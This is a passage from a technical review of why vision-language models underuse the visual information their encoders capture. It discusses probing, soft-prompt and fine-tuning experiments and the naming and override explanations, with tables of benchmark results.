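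The VLMs answered the same questions in multiple-choice form. When a task involved several pictures, the researchers stitched them into one image.

### The gap between readout and answer

These are the results for the DINOv2 version:

| Task | Encoder read directly | VLM | VLM with blank image | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 25% |
| Semantic correspondence | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 25% |
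| Object affordance | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 25% |
| Depth | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 50% |
| Art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 50% |
| 3D object awareness | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% | 32.5% |

The direct readout beat the VLM on every task for all four encoders. Averaged over the encoders, the gap ranged from 15 points on semantic correspondence to 45 points on low-level matching. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks when read directly, but the VLM built on it was not the best on any of them.

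In the blank-image test, Fu and colleagues replaced the picture in each question with an empty one. If a VLM relies on the picture, its accuracy should drop. With DINOv2, accuracy dropped by 5.6 points on depth and 8.4 on art style, stayed about the same on object affordance and 3D object awareness, and rose on the other two tasks. The VLMs also chose each answer letter about as often with the picture as without it, which suggests that they mostly followed the language model's preference for certain letters. Such a preference can push accuracy below chance, because a model that always answers "A" is right only as often as A is the correct answer.

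Fu and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers trained the vision encoder together with the rest of the model. Stitching the images together does not seem to be the main cause either, since three VLMs that accept separate images scored 32.0%, 34.0% and 43.0% on 3D object awareness.

On four of the tasks, the researchers also applied their readouts to the image positions in the projector and the language model's layers. The readouts generally worked about as well there as on the encoder, so the information had reached the language model. The sharpest drops came in the last layer, where they could not have harmed the answer because no later layer attends to the image positions. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports an earlier decline, in which visual information improves in the first layers and then deteriorates.

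### What the readouts were given

The direct readouts performed a simpler task than the VLMs. For the matching tasks, Fu and colleagues first located the marked points and then specified which vectors to compare. The VLM had to find the red circles, read their labels, compare the right points and turn the result into a letter. The 81.9% therefore shows that the encoder's vectors contain the information needed for matching, but not that the language model has a procedure for using it. If that procedure is missing, the model has the information but not the latent capability, and fine-tuning would have to teach it.

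The depth score of 88.7% also reflects what the DPT head learned. All four encoders scored between 84.0% and 88.7% on depth, but between 53.2% and 81.9% on low-level matching. The similar depth scores may mean that all four represent depth well, or that much of each score comes from the trained head.

A control task is one way to check a trained readout. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained linear probes on the real labels and then on randomly shuffled ones. A probe that also does well on shuffled labels is memorising its training examples. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that a probe's accuracy means little without such a control, and that differences in accuracy between layers do not measure lost information.

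A probe can also miss information that is there. For spatial relations such as "left of", Chandhok and colleagues found that the VLMs' written answers were correct more often than the predictions of probes on the encoder and projector. They took this as a sign of weak encoders, but the language model gets all its information about the picture from the encoder. If its answers depended on the picture, the encoder's output must have contained the information in a form that the probes could not read. The probes used the average of the patch vectors, which may have blurred the positions of objects.

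*Encoded but Unused* tries to account for imperfect probes by putting lower bounds on its estimates. It attributes 84.4% of LLaVA's errors on visual attributes to information that the model encoded but failed to use, with a lower bound of 77.5%. For a Qwen model, the estimate is 70.0% and the lower bound is 61.0%. Probe errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between what these models encode and what they use.

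### The prompt-tuning experiment

Perhaps the VLMs could do these tasks but misunderstood the questions. To test this, Fu and colleagues put learned soft prompts of 1, 5 or 10 vectors in front of the ordinary prompt. For each task, they trained the vectors from random starting values on 1,000 labelled questions to raise the probability of the correct answer letter, and kept everything else frozen. The longest prompt had 40,960 trained numbers.

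The first vector improved accuracy slightly. Further vectors added little, and the gains levelled off somewhere between one and five vectors. The VLMs remained much less accurate than the direct readouts, and Fu and colleagues concluded that sensitivity to the prompt was not the bottleneck.

The experiment is good evidence that the model isn't simply misunderstanding the task, because a thousand correct answers should be enough for a soft prompt to convey the reply format and the task's general aim. It is weaker evidence that no prompt could work, since training might have missed a better one. The small gains fit the theory of a simplified transformer, in which a fixed prefix cannot create a new matching rule.

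### Fine-tuning one part at a time

Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned the vision encoder, the projector and the language model separately, on 5,000 examples per task. They used LoRA to give each part the same number of trained parameters, 16.7 million. Training the language model produced the largest gain in accuracy on most tasks. The improvement was smaller on 3D object awareness, where the training images were computer renderings and the test covered a wider range of objects.

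The researchers also measured how closely the frequencies of the model's answer letters matched those of the correct answers. Let p be the share of questions for which the model chooses a given letter, and q the share for which that letter is correct. The total variation distance is

½ × Σ |p − q|

with the sum taken over all letters. Suppose each of four letters is correct a quarter of the time, but the model answers "A" 70% of the time and each other letter 10% of the time. The distance is then ½ × (0.45 + 3 × 0.15) = 0.45.

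| Task | Original VLM | Encoder tuned | Projector tuned | Language model tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 0.494 | 0.500 | 0.364 | 0.121 |
| Semantic correspondence | 0.337 | 0.393 | 0.391 | 0.078 |
| Object affordance | 0.521 | 0.593 | 0.391 | 0.190 |
| Depth | 0.043 | 0.146 | 0.040 | 0.103 |
| Art style | 0.259 | 0.474 | 0.118 | 0.071 |
| 3D object awareness | 0.386 | 0.161 | 0.105 | 0.069 |

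Tuning the language model brought the frequencies of the answer letters closest to the correct ones on every task except depth, where the original VLM was already close. Accuracy also rose, which the letter frequencies alone could not show, because random guesses in the right proportions would also give a distance close to 0. On the matching tasks, the tuned language model attended more to the marked points, especially in layers 4 to 6.

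Retraining the projector was enough to make LLaVA name objects, but it helped less with matching. Naming an object may only require better input vectors, whereas matching requires comparing two points. A projector of this kind converts each patch vector separately, so the comparison has to happen in the attention layers of the encoder or the language model.

Fine-tuning used five times as many examples as prompt tuning and trained about 400 times as many parameters as the longest prompt. These experiments therefore can't separate the benefit of changing the language model's weights from the benefit of more data and more trained parameters.

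### A second component test

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views*, found a similar pattern with MindCube, a benchmark about the layout of rooms and other scenes. The model receives several photographs of a scene taken from different positions and answers questions such as what is to the left of a white jar from the viewpoint of the fourth photograph. The object asked about is often outside that photograph, so the model has to combine the views.

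The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 10,000 questions with their answers. After 57 training steps, they compared three versions on 1,050 test questions. In the "Among" scenes, the camera moves around a central object with other objects on all sides. In "Around", it circles a small group of objects, and in "Rotation", it turns on the spot.

| Part tuned | Overall | Among | Around | Rotation |
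|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.81% | 36.0% | 45.2% | 34.0% |
| Vision encoder only | 37.81% | 37.0% | 45.6% | 30.5% |
| Language model only | 51.43% | 50.0% | 68.8% | 34.0% |
| All parts | 52.67% | 52.5% | 67.6% | 34.5% |

Tuning only the language model produced over 90% of the gain from tuning everything. Tuning only the encoder produced no overall gain, though a longer run might have. None of the versions improved noticeably on the rotation questions, so tuning the language model does not help with every kind of spatial question.

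Wang and colleagues also tried text prompts on the frozen model. Asking it to reason step by step raised accuracy from 37.81% to 40.48%, and asking it to write out a map of the scene first raised it to 41.33%. Even putting a correct map in the prompt did not help much, as accuracy fell to 32.00% when the model had to answer at once and reached 41.43% when it could reason first. The model apparently could not reliably work out directions from a known layout. Failure to recognise the objects can't explain the remaining errors, because the map listed the position of every object and camera.

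Part of the fine-tuning gain could also come from patterns in the wording of the questions. Wang and colleagues removed words such as "left" and "back" that described the camera positions, and the fine-tuned model still reached 52.8%, compared with 38.57% for the frozen one. So those words were not the main source of the gain. Running the fine-tuned model on blank images would show how much of the gain depends on the photographs.

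MindCube supports the conclusion that the language model is the part to train for such tasks. It does not show what a soft prompt could do, because the prompts in this comparison were written in ordinary words.

### Where the learned vectors go

Newer experiments suggest that Fu and colleagues may have used a less effective kind of soft prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes soft prompts for object detection with a frozen Qwen3-VL-8B. The model has to write the coordinates of a box around every object of the requested classes. The score, mean average precision (mAP), runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the model finds the right objects and places the boxes accurately.

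The researchers varied the position and starting values of the learned vectors on nine datasets, using ten annotated images per dataset. The frozen model averaged 8.9 mAP without a soft prompt.

| Position of the learned vectors | Starting values | Average mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Before the image and the question | A space character | 9.6 |
| Between the image and the question | Random | 9.9 |
| Between the image and the question | A space character | 12.4 |

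Initialising the learned vectors from a space character hardly changes the meaning of the prompt, so training starts from the model's normal behaviour. Placing the vectors between the image and the question lets them attend to the image. With both choices, the gain was 3.5 points. Changing either one reduced it to 1.0 point or less.

Fu and colleagues started the vectors at random values and placed them at the start of the prompt. Better starting values or a different position might have increased their small gains, but detection is a different task, and the best position varied. On a dataset of aerial airport photographs, putting the question before the image, with the learned vectors between them, worked better (11.4 mAP against 8.0). *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* also finds that text before the image can improve the image's vectors inside the language model.

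In a separate experiment, the researchers adapted π0.5, a robot-control model in which a VLM passes information to a second module that produces movements. The original model succeeded 5.0% of the time on a task of moving objects from a kitchen counter to a cabinet. Adding eight learned vectors at the VLM's input lowered this to 1.7%, and changing their number or the training settings did not reliably help. With 16 vectors at the VLM's input and another 16 at the movement module's input, success rose to 23.3%, the same as with LoRA on the VLM. So when a prompt fails at one point in a frozen model, prompts elsewhere may still work.

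### Longer prompts and prefix tuning

In the detection experiments, the best soft prompt length was usually between one and three vectors. On a dataset of plants or animals, the score was 27.6 without a soft prompt and 5.9 with eight vectors. With only ten training images, a longer prompt can easily fit details that do not carry over to the test. Fu and colleagues had 1,000 examples per task, which might have been enough to train longer prompts, but their results had already levelled off.

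Prefix tuning, which adds vectors at every layer, could have a larger effect. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Pre-trained Representation Space*, tested a version of it on earlier multimodal models. These are their results on VQAv2, a collection of everyday questions about photographs:

| Model | No tuning | Prefix tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFA | 25.9% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
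| BLIP | 5.0% | 30.1% | 74.9% |

Prefix tuning nearly matched full fine-tuning in OFA but fell far short of it in BLIP. In OFA, it beat LoRA, which reached 50.3%. The gain in BLIP may have little to do with vision, because the Frozen system scored 39.1% on VQAv2 even with blacked-out images, more than BLIP did with a prefix.

Kim and colleagues found that the benefit of adding more prefix vectors levelled off at around 16. They describe adding the vectors to the model's input tokens, so their study does not isolate the effect of adding vectors at every layer. It also shows that results from one model can poorly predict results from another.

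They also measured how many independent directions the models' last-layer vectors used. In BLIP-2, full fine-tuning reduced this measure from 68.2% to 47.0%, while prefix tuning left it unchanged. Even when a learned prompt can't replace fine-tuning, it can be a useful first step. Running prefix tuning before full fine-tuning raised OFA's accuracy to 76.8%, slightly above full fine-tuning alone.

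### A closer contest with fine-tuning

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* also compares soft prompts with LoRA on 20 detection datasets. Both were trained on the same ten images per dataset. The soft prompts had one to three vectors, with an average of 7,168 trained parameters, while the best LoRA version had 174.6 million.

| Kind of image | Class names only | Soft prompt | LoRA |
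|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | 6.4 | 9.0 | 20.2 |
| Documents | 7.5 | 14.6 | 19.9 |
| Plants and animals | 25.0 | 27.7 | 28.6 |
| Industrial | 8.2 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Medical | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Sports | 8.6 | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| Other | 9.1 | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| All datasets | 10.8 | 14.2 | 14.2 |

LoRA and the soft prompts had equal averages, but LoRA scored more than twice as high on aerial images, and the soft prompts did better on sports. The best hard prompts, found by an automatic search, averaged 12.5. Most of these figures come from single training runs, and scores varied by 20% to 28% between runs, so small differences are unreliable.

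Outside the task, the LoRA version in the table lost 35% of the original model's accuracy on NaturalBench, a set of general questions about images. The soft prompts caused no such loss, since users can leave them out for other tasks.

The researchers take their results as a sign that the frozen model already contained much of the information the tasks required, but the labelled images could also have supplied some of it. The learned vectors came to resemble patches of the target objects when the researchers left the class name out of the question, but not when they included it. With the name included, the researchers think the vectors worked more like general instructions. The vectors can therefore carry a description of what to look for, as well as bring out an existing ability.

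On medical images, neither method scored far above zero, whereas a specialised detector reached 35.3 after fine-tuning on the same images. The researchers conclude that the VLM lacked the necessary knowledge. That is plausible, but the failure of two methods with ten images does not establish it. Probing the vision encoder could show whether it separates the relevant structures.

The gains were also smaller in another model, Gemma-4-12B. On eight datasets where scores were not close to zero, the average rose only from 10.0 to 10.8. The settings the researchers chose had raised the score by 11.0 on examples held back from training, so ten images were too few to predict the benefit reliably.

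### Larger models

The models in Fu and colleagues' main experiments had 7-billion-parameter language models, and MindCube's component test used an even smaller VLM. Larger language models may make better use of the same image vectors. Chandhok and colleagues tested LLaVA-NEXT on dog breeds at 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, and the models answered 31.0%, 36.9% and 49.4% of the questions correctly. Linear probes on their vision encoders scored between 90.4% and 91.0%, so even the largest model fell more than 40 points short. Soft prompts might also work better in larger VLMs, as they did in the larger text-only models that Lester and colleagues tested, but the dog-breed comparison can't confirm this because it didn't use soft prompts.

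## Why does visual information fail to reach the answer?

Fu and colleagues showed that VLMs perform worse than direct readouts of their own vision encoders, but they did not explain why. Later studies support two explanations. The naming explanation is that a VLM compares things mostly through words, so it fails when it has no word for what the picture shows. The override explanation is that the model encodes the visual evidence but answers from expectations it learned from text, for example by calling a blue banana yellow. A prompt could address the first problem by supplying the missing word, and the second by telling the model to rely on the picture.

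### Object parts with and without names

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the naming explanation on pairs of photographs that show the same kind of object. For example, the model sees a marked point on one bicycle and has to pick the matching point on another from four options. Some points, such as the pedal, have familiar names, while others, such as the junction between the handlebars and the stem, don't. The researchers sorted the points by hand, which gave 11,362 questions about nameable parts and 11,792 about unnameable ones.

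They asked each question twice, once requiring the model to give a letter immediately and once telling it to think step by step first. They also applied a probe that needs no training, which compares the language model's internal vectors for the 30 × 30 pixel squares around each point. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Model | Parts | Direct answer | Step by step | Probe | Probe minus better answer |
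|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Nameable | 36.6% | 57.4% | 68.7% | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Unnameable | 32.4% | 42.2% | 60.2% | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Nameable | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Unnameable | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% | 13.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Nameable | 34.3% | 46.7% | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Unnameable | 28.2% | 34.4% | 51.1% | 16.7 |

With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B came within 3.3 points of the probe on nameable parts but stayed 13.7 points behind on unnameable ones. The written reasoning suggests that the models match points by comparing verbal descriptions, which can fail when two options get the same description. In one example, Qwen3-VL-2B called the marked point on an aeroplane the nose cone, described the four options and chose the one it had also called the nose cone. In a question about a car, it described two of the options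 as the top of the rear window and chose the wrong one.

The pattern did not hold for the weakest models, InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B, where the gap between probe and answer was larger on nameable parts. Both models scored close to chance when they answered directly, so they may lack the basic ability to do the task. Gemma-3-12B followed the pattern weakly, with gaps of 3.5 points on nameable parts and 5.1 on unnameable ones.

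### Unfamiliar shapes and faces

Nameable parts may also be easier for other reasons, since the probe scored higher on them too. In a more controlled test, Shahgir and colleagues showed the model a drawing of a shape and had it find the same shape in a second picture. They used ten common shapes, such as stars and circles, and randomly generated closed curves that they call squiggles.

| Model | Shapes | Direct answer | Step by step | Probe |
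|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Common | 54.1% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Squiggles | 29.0% | 27.3% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Common | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Common | 72.7% | 91.8% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Squiggles | 40.2% | 42.9% | 89.3% |

Step-by-step reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy on common shapes but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on squiggles by 19.4 points. When a shape had no name, the models wrote vague or invented descriptions. In one reply, Qwen3-VL-2B described a squiggle as a tangled mass with a "roof-like" top, which led it to the wrong option. The Gemma models, however, gained 2 to 3 points on squiggles.

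One way to test whether the models form words for shapes internally is the logit lens, which converts a vector from any layer into the vocabulary token it most resembles. At an image position on a star, Gemma-3-12B's vectors resembled "triangle" and "pointed" around layers 31 to 33 and "star" from about layer 34. At a position on a squiggle, the token was "legs".

Faces fit the naming explanation less well. Qwen3-VL-8B matched 83.9% of the faces of celebrities it could name and 65.7% of computer-generated faces. The probe's accuracy differed by a similar amount, so the gap between probe and answer was almost the same for both groups, at 7.6 and 8.4 points. Step-by-step reasoning also lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy on the celebrities from 77.1% to 59.2%, so being able to name something doesn't guarantee that reasoning in words will help.

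### Teaching names and teaching comparison

If missing names cause the failure, teaching the model names should help. Shahgir and colleagues fine-tuned two small VLMs to name ten squiggles, trying three sets of names. Each training example paired a single picture of one or two shapes with a question such as "What is this shape called?", so the models never practised comparing two pictures. They were then tested on the original matching task.

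| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings, such as "0QK2Z2" | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| Human names, such as "Mary" | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Object names, such as "brick" | 86.0% | 50.5% |

All the names helped, even meaningless ones, and Qwen's written reasoning now relied on them. For instance, Qwen would identify the marked squiggle as a stack of bricks and look for the other stack of bricks. But Qwen did best with object names and Gemma with random strings. Shahgir and colleagues suggest that the length of the names in tokens may be part of the reason. The probe's accuracy also rose after this training, so the training had made the models' internal vectors for the shapes easier to tell apart, in addition to teaching the models names.

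The names a model was taught don't help it with a squiggle it has never seen. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore fine-tuned the same two models directly on the matching task, using 1,000 pairs of pictures. They then tested the models on new squiggles and on mazes, which look nothing like squiggles. They measured a squiggle's complexity by the number of points that define its curve, and a maze's by its grid size.

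| Test shapes | Qwen3-VL-2B before | Qwen3-VL-2B after | Gemma-3-4B before | Gemma-3-4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles, 30 points (as in training) | 28.8% | 98.7% | 31.9% | 98.7% |
| Squiggles, 50 points | 25.9% | 76.1% | 27.2% | 82.7% |
| Squiggles, 100 points | 28.7% | 61.4% | 27.0% | 63.2% |
| Mazes, size 3 | 36.8% | 99.0% | 36.3% | 99.9% |
| Mazes, size 6 | 25.9% | 82.2% | 28.6% | 97.1% |
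| Mazes, size 10 | 24.0% | 62.8% | 28.0% | 81.1% |

Accuracy fell as the shapes became more complex, but it stayed far above chance even on large mazes. The models had never learned names for mazes, so they must have become better at comparing the shapes themselves. This doesn't show whether 1,000 examples bring out an existing ability or teach a new one.

The training also helped Qwen3-VL-2B on photographs, raising its accuracy on unfamiliar faces from 41.1% to 60.4%. However, it gained 15.7 points on nameable object parts and only 5.7 on unnameable ones. This is surprising if the training mainly replaced a word-based method with direct visual comparison.

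### A probe with the same information as the model

*Seen but Unsaid* disputes the naming explanation. Shahgir and colleagues, like Fu and colleagues, told their probe where the marked points are. In addition, when the correct option is an exact copy of the reference shape, comparing the two squares shows little more than that their pixels are identical. When the squiggle test was repeated, this kind of probe was almost perfect on the vision encoder's output, before the language model had processed it.

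A fairer probe reads only the vector at the position where the model starts its answer. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of these squiggle questions correctly, while the probe recovered the right option for 64%. For nameable shapes, both accuracies were higher, but the gap between them differed by only 1.8 points. Names therefore seem to help the model work out which shapes match, but not to use the result.

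The information also got lost at different points in different tasks:

- **Exact copies of shapes.** The result of the comparison reached the answer position, but the model did not use it. Amplifying that signal two or four times changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.
- **Matching object parts.** The fairer probe did no better than the model's own answers (43.3% against 43.8%), although the vectors at the image positions still contained much of the information. The result of the comparison had not reached the answer position.

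These models encode each picture separately, so the language model has to compare them through attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 32 attention heads did much of the matching for exact copies. Spreading their attention evenly over the first picture lowered accuracy on squiggles by 17 points, to about chance. The same change lowered accuracy on object parts by only 2 points, because the model was hardly using these heads to match parts.

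Training could change that. Applying LoRA to the query and key matrices of only these heads, using 2,000 examples, raised accuracy on object parts from 43.0% to 71.2%. Training the same number of random heads from the same layers raised it to 67.7%, and a LoRA of similar size spread over all layers raised it to 79.2%. Training therefore mattered more than the choice of heads. The gains also carried over to other benchmarks that require matching points.

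This fits the theory that a fixed prefix cannot create a new matching rule. But the LoRA applied to all layers improved these same heads mostly by changing their inputs, and the original query and key matrices worked much better with the new inputs. A learned prompt can change those inputs too, though less flexibly, so the fact that the matrices are frozen isn't enough to show that prompting must fail here.

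### When expectations override the picture

Studies of the override explanation use pictures that contradict what is usual. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten VLMs on 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. The models usually chose the visible colour, at rates from 58% for an 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 model to 96% for the best models. In the weaker families, larger models chose it more often. A 26-billion-parameter InternVL2 reached 87%, and Qwen2-VL rose from 75% at 7 billion parameters to 96% at 72 billion.

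Linear probes could recover the colour information a tenth of the way through the language model. They scored above 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and were about equally confident whether the model's answer was right or wrong. The wrong answers therefore don't look like failures of perception. The researchers add that probes trained on specific colour labels would be a stricter test.

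At the answer position, the visible colour overtook the expected one between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. The researchers also found that a model's success depended on how far ahead the visible colour was in the last layer. This nearly restates the result, since the last layer's scores determine the answer.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers ran each model on a normal picture, such as a yellow banana, and copied its internal vectors into the run on a blue banana. Copying the vectors at all positions of one middle layer switched between 60% and 84% of the answers from the visible colour to the usual one. Copying only the vector at the last position switched at most 1%. The colour information was therefore still at the image positions in that layer, and the answer depended on it. The experiment does not show that expectations suppressed the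 visual evidence, because the copied vectors came from a picture that showed the usual colour.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tests suppression more directly. Disabling certain attention heads changed 68% to 96% of the answers that followed expectations about colour, but at most 7.5% of those that followed the picture. On stranger scenes with open-ended answers, the ranges were 38% to 59% and 4% to 14%, respectively. The study used different prompt templates to ask for the visible and expected answers. The heads may therefore carry expectations that a prompt asks for, and may not cause every error users encounter.

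In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) studied such conflicts in eleven open models with eight designs. They counted a picture as a conflict only if the model preferred the expected answer without the picture. With the picture, the models chose the visible answer in 64% to 82% of cases. They did so less often when the picture was blurred or the expectation was strong, but together these two factors explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases. Blur and noise also made GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 choose the visible answer less often.

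Visual evidence moved from the image positions to the answer position between 53% and 74% of the way through the network, whether or not the picture contradicted expectations. Disabling the 20 attention heads that contributed most to the visible answer reversed 4% to 25% of the correct answers in most designs. Tripling these heads' contribution corrected only 12% to 33% of the cases in which the model had answered from expectation instead of the picture. Because the models read ordinary pictures by the same route, override does not appear to be a separate fault that could be switched off.

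### Extra legs and blurred pictures

The override is much stronger in counting. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used 197 pairs of normal and edited pictures, where the edit changes a familiar number, such as by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it counted the normal picture correctly, it gave the same answer for the edited one.

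The correct number was often present inside the model. In 49.8% of cases where the 3-billion-parameter model gave the familiar number, a reliable probe at some middle layer assigned the correct number a probability above 50%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the share was 62.5%. The remaining cases may be failures of perception or of the probe.

To find where the evidence affects the answer, the researchers copied the vector at the last position of the prompt from the edited picture's run into the normal picture's run. The copy had almost no effect in the early and middle layers, and its effect more than tripled at layer 27 of 36. Even at the last layer, where it captures the edit's whole influence on the answer, it moved the score of the correct number relative to the familiar one by only 0.30. That multiplies the odds between the two numbers by

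e^0.30 ≈ 1.35

which is rarely enough to overturn a strong preference. The visible number was thus available inside the model in many cases but had little influence on what the model answered.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how often models get credit on ordinary benchmarks for answers that don't depend on visual detail. They blurred the pictures from twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until object outlines disappeared. Averaged over the benchmarks, LLaVA-7B gave the same answer at every step for 48.1% of the questions, and two Qwen models did so for about 30%. On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% at the strongest blur. However, 93.3% of the answers that never changed were correct.

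If a model's answer stays the same when the picture is blurred, the model could answer without the fine detail. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a VLM uses the details its encoder captures. An unchanged answer isn't always a sign of override, though, since a blurred picture can still show that a scene is a beach and not a kitchen.

### Diagrams and scatter plots

Diagrams and charts have fewer familiar associations, so expectations explain less of the failure. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on simple diagrams of five labelled nodes joined by arrows. The model named an arrow's colour correctly 80.6% of the time, but its direction only 53.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

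Linear probes could still recover the direction from the language model's vectors with above-chance accuracy. For properties of arrows, they did poorly at individual positions in the vision encoder. For most properties, accuracy rose sharply at the words in the question that named the nodes. The language model apparently gathers information from several image positions once the question has identified the arrow. The probes did about as well after the projector as before it, so the projector was not the bottleneck.

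The evidence on arrow direction is weaker than the word "recover" suggests. Yoshida and colleagues counted any score above chance as success. For the image, they reported the best position in each layer, and that selection alone can push a score above chance. To test whether the model used the informative vectors, they replaced them with an average vector. This lowered accuracy by up to 55.7 points for node shape, so the model did use that information. The test could not show whether the model used arrow direction, because its accuracy was already close to chance.

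Some models do lose information between the encoder and the language model when they process scatter plots. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) tested three VLMs on plots with 1 to 16 points, each with its own combination of shape and colour. All three models always counted one point correctly and never counted 16 correctly.

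Linear probes recovered the coordinates of each point from all three vision encoders with 100% accuracy. In LLaVA-OneVision, probe accuracy dropped sharply inside the language model and stayed low. In LLaMA-3.2, it rose as the language model processed the image but never reached the encoder's level. It stayed fairly high in InternVL3, which was also the best of the three at answering. Lower probe accuracy may only mean that the language model stores the coordinates in a less accessible form, but the match between probe accuracy and the models' performance suggests a real problem in passing the coordinates from the encoder to the language model.

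### When reasoning in words helps

Step-by-step prompts have mixed effects on other visual tasks, as they do on shapes. In *VisRes Bench* (2025), a set of visual reasoning problems, every model did better at every level of difficulty with its thinking mode on. Without it, open models scored close to chance (25%). The gains were largest on problems about a single attribute, which are well suited to words.

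*Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) found that prompts such as "think step by step" spread the model's attention over more of the picture and drew it away from the regions relevant to the question. Prompts that directed the model to the relevant region had the opposite effect. Correct answers were correlated with more attention to relevant regions, which could explain why reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy on questions about visual detail.

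Reasoning in words also depends on a correct first description of the image. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) found that blurring or removing medical images reduced accuracy more for step-by-step answers than for direct ones. The direct answers may have relied more on associations in the question's text, so their smaller drop does not necessarily mean they were more reliable.

### What a prompt in words can repair

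A hard prompt is most likely to help when the model can already carry out each step in words. In the nameable-shapes test in *Seen but Unsaid*, Qwen3-VL-8B could name the marked shape and could find the letter next to a shape when given the shape's name. Its success rates on these two steps imply about 82% accuracy on the whole task, but it scored only 63%. A prompt that made it write the shape's name first could plausibly close much of that gap.

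A user can also supply the missing information. Tartaglini and colleagues put the correct coordinates of every point into the prompt, which substantially improved LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision on basic questions, such as the distance between two points. Asking the models to list the coordinates themselves helped little or made them worse, because their lists contained errors. The correct list helps only because the user has already identified what the image shows, as when a user types in a museum's name.

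Some visual information is hard to use in verbal form. Supplying correct coordinates made all three models less accurate on questions about the overall pattern of 16 to 128 points, such as how strongly two variables correlate. *A failure of Imagination* likewise found that Qwen2.5-VL models counted rectangles and trapeziums far less accurately from the coordinates of their edges than from a picture.

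Rewording the question does little when a model has a strong expectation about the answer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked three models about colour in eight different wordings, and the winning colour was the same in all eight for 81.7% of the pictures. When Zhou and colleagues replaced "How many legs does this animal have?" with an instruction to count the legs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B still gave the normal picture's answer in 120 of 132 cases. Editing the picture doesn't help much either. Vankadaru and DuTell found that sharpening the unexpected object did not make models rely more on the picture, and cropping to the object usually made them rely on the picture less.

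Wording can matter more when it changes what the question asks for. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, models shown a snowplow clearing sand answered "sand" or "snow" depending on the prompt template. Asking what is visible in this particular picture is therefore worth trying, although the counting results show that an explicit instruction often fails.

Training has worked much better when a model can't solve the task by putting what it sees into words. A thousand training examples were enough for near-perfect matching of simple unfamiliar shapes. Fine-tuning on edited pictures raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on unexpected counts from 11.6% to 65.2%, but the training and test pictures came from the same benchmark, so memorised answers may account for part of the gain. Adding a computed direction to a model's internal vectors, without changing its weights, improved answers about unusual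 colours by at most 3.8 points.

Scatter plots were harder to fix. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples raised the average scores of the three VLMs that Tartaglini and colleagues tested from 54.2–67.1% to 77.7–85.9%. Even this much relevant data did not make the models reliable on these tasks, and the researchers suspect a limit in how current VLMs connect vision and language. A different training method might do better.

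## What if the vision encoder never learned to recognise the subject?

When a VLM fails to match two squiggles, its vision encoder has often captured enough information to match them. But the encoder may produce the same vectors for an unfamiliar museum as for a similar building across town, and then nothing later in the model can tell the two apart. Liang and colleagues, who reported the case of the Portuguese Synagogue, investigated whether such gaps limit VLMs and what kind of training closes them.

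### Four combinations of knowledge

Liang and colleagues distinguish four combinations of visual and textual knowledge:

| | Language model knows the fact | Language model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder recognises the subject | The VLM can answer | The VLM may name the subject but can't answer |
| Encoder doesn't recognise it | The VLM needs the name from the user | The VLM lacks both |

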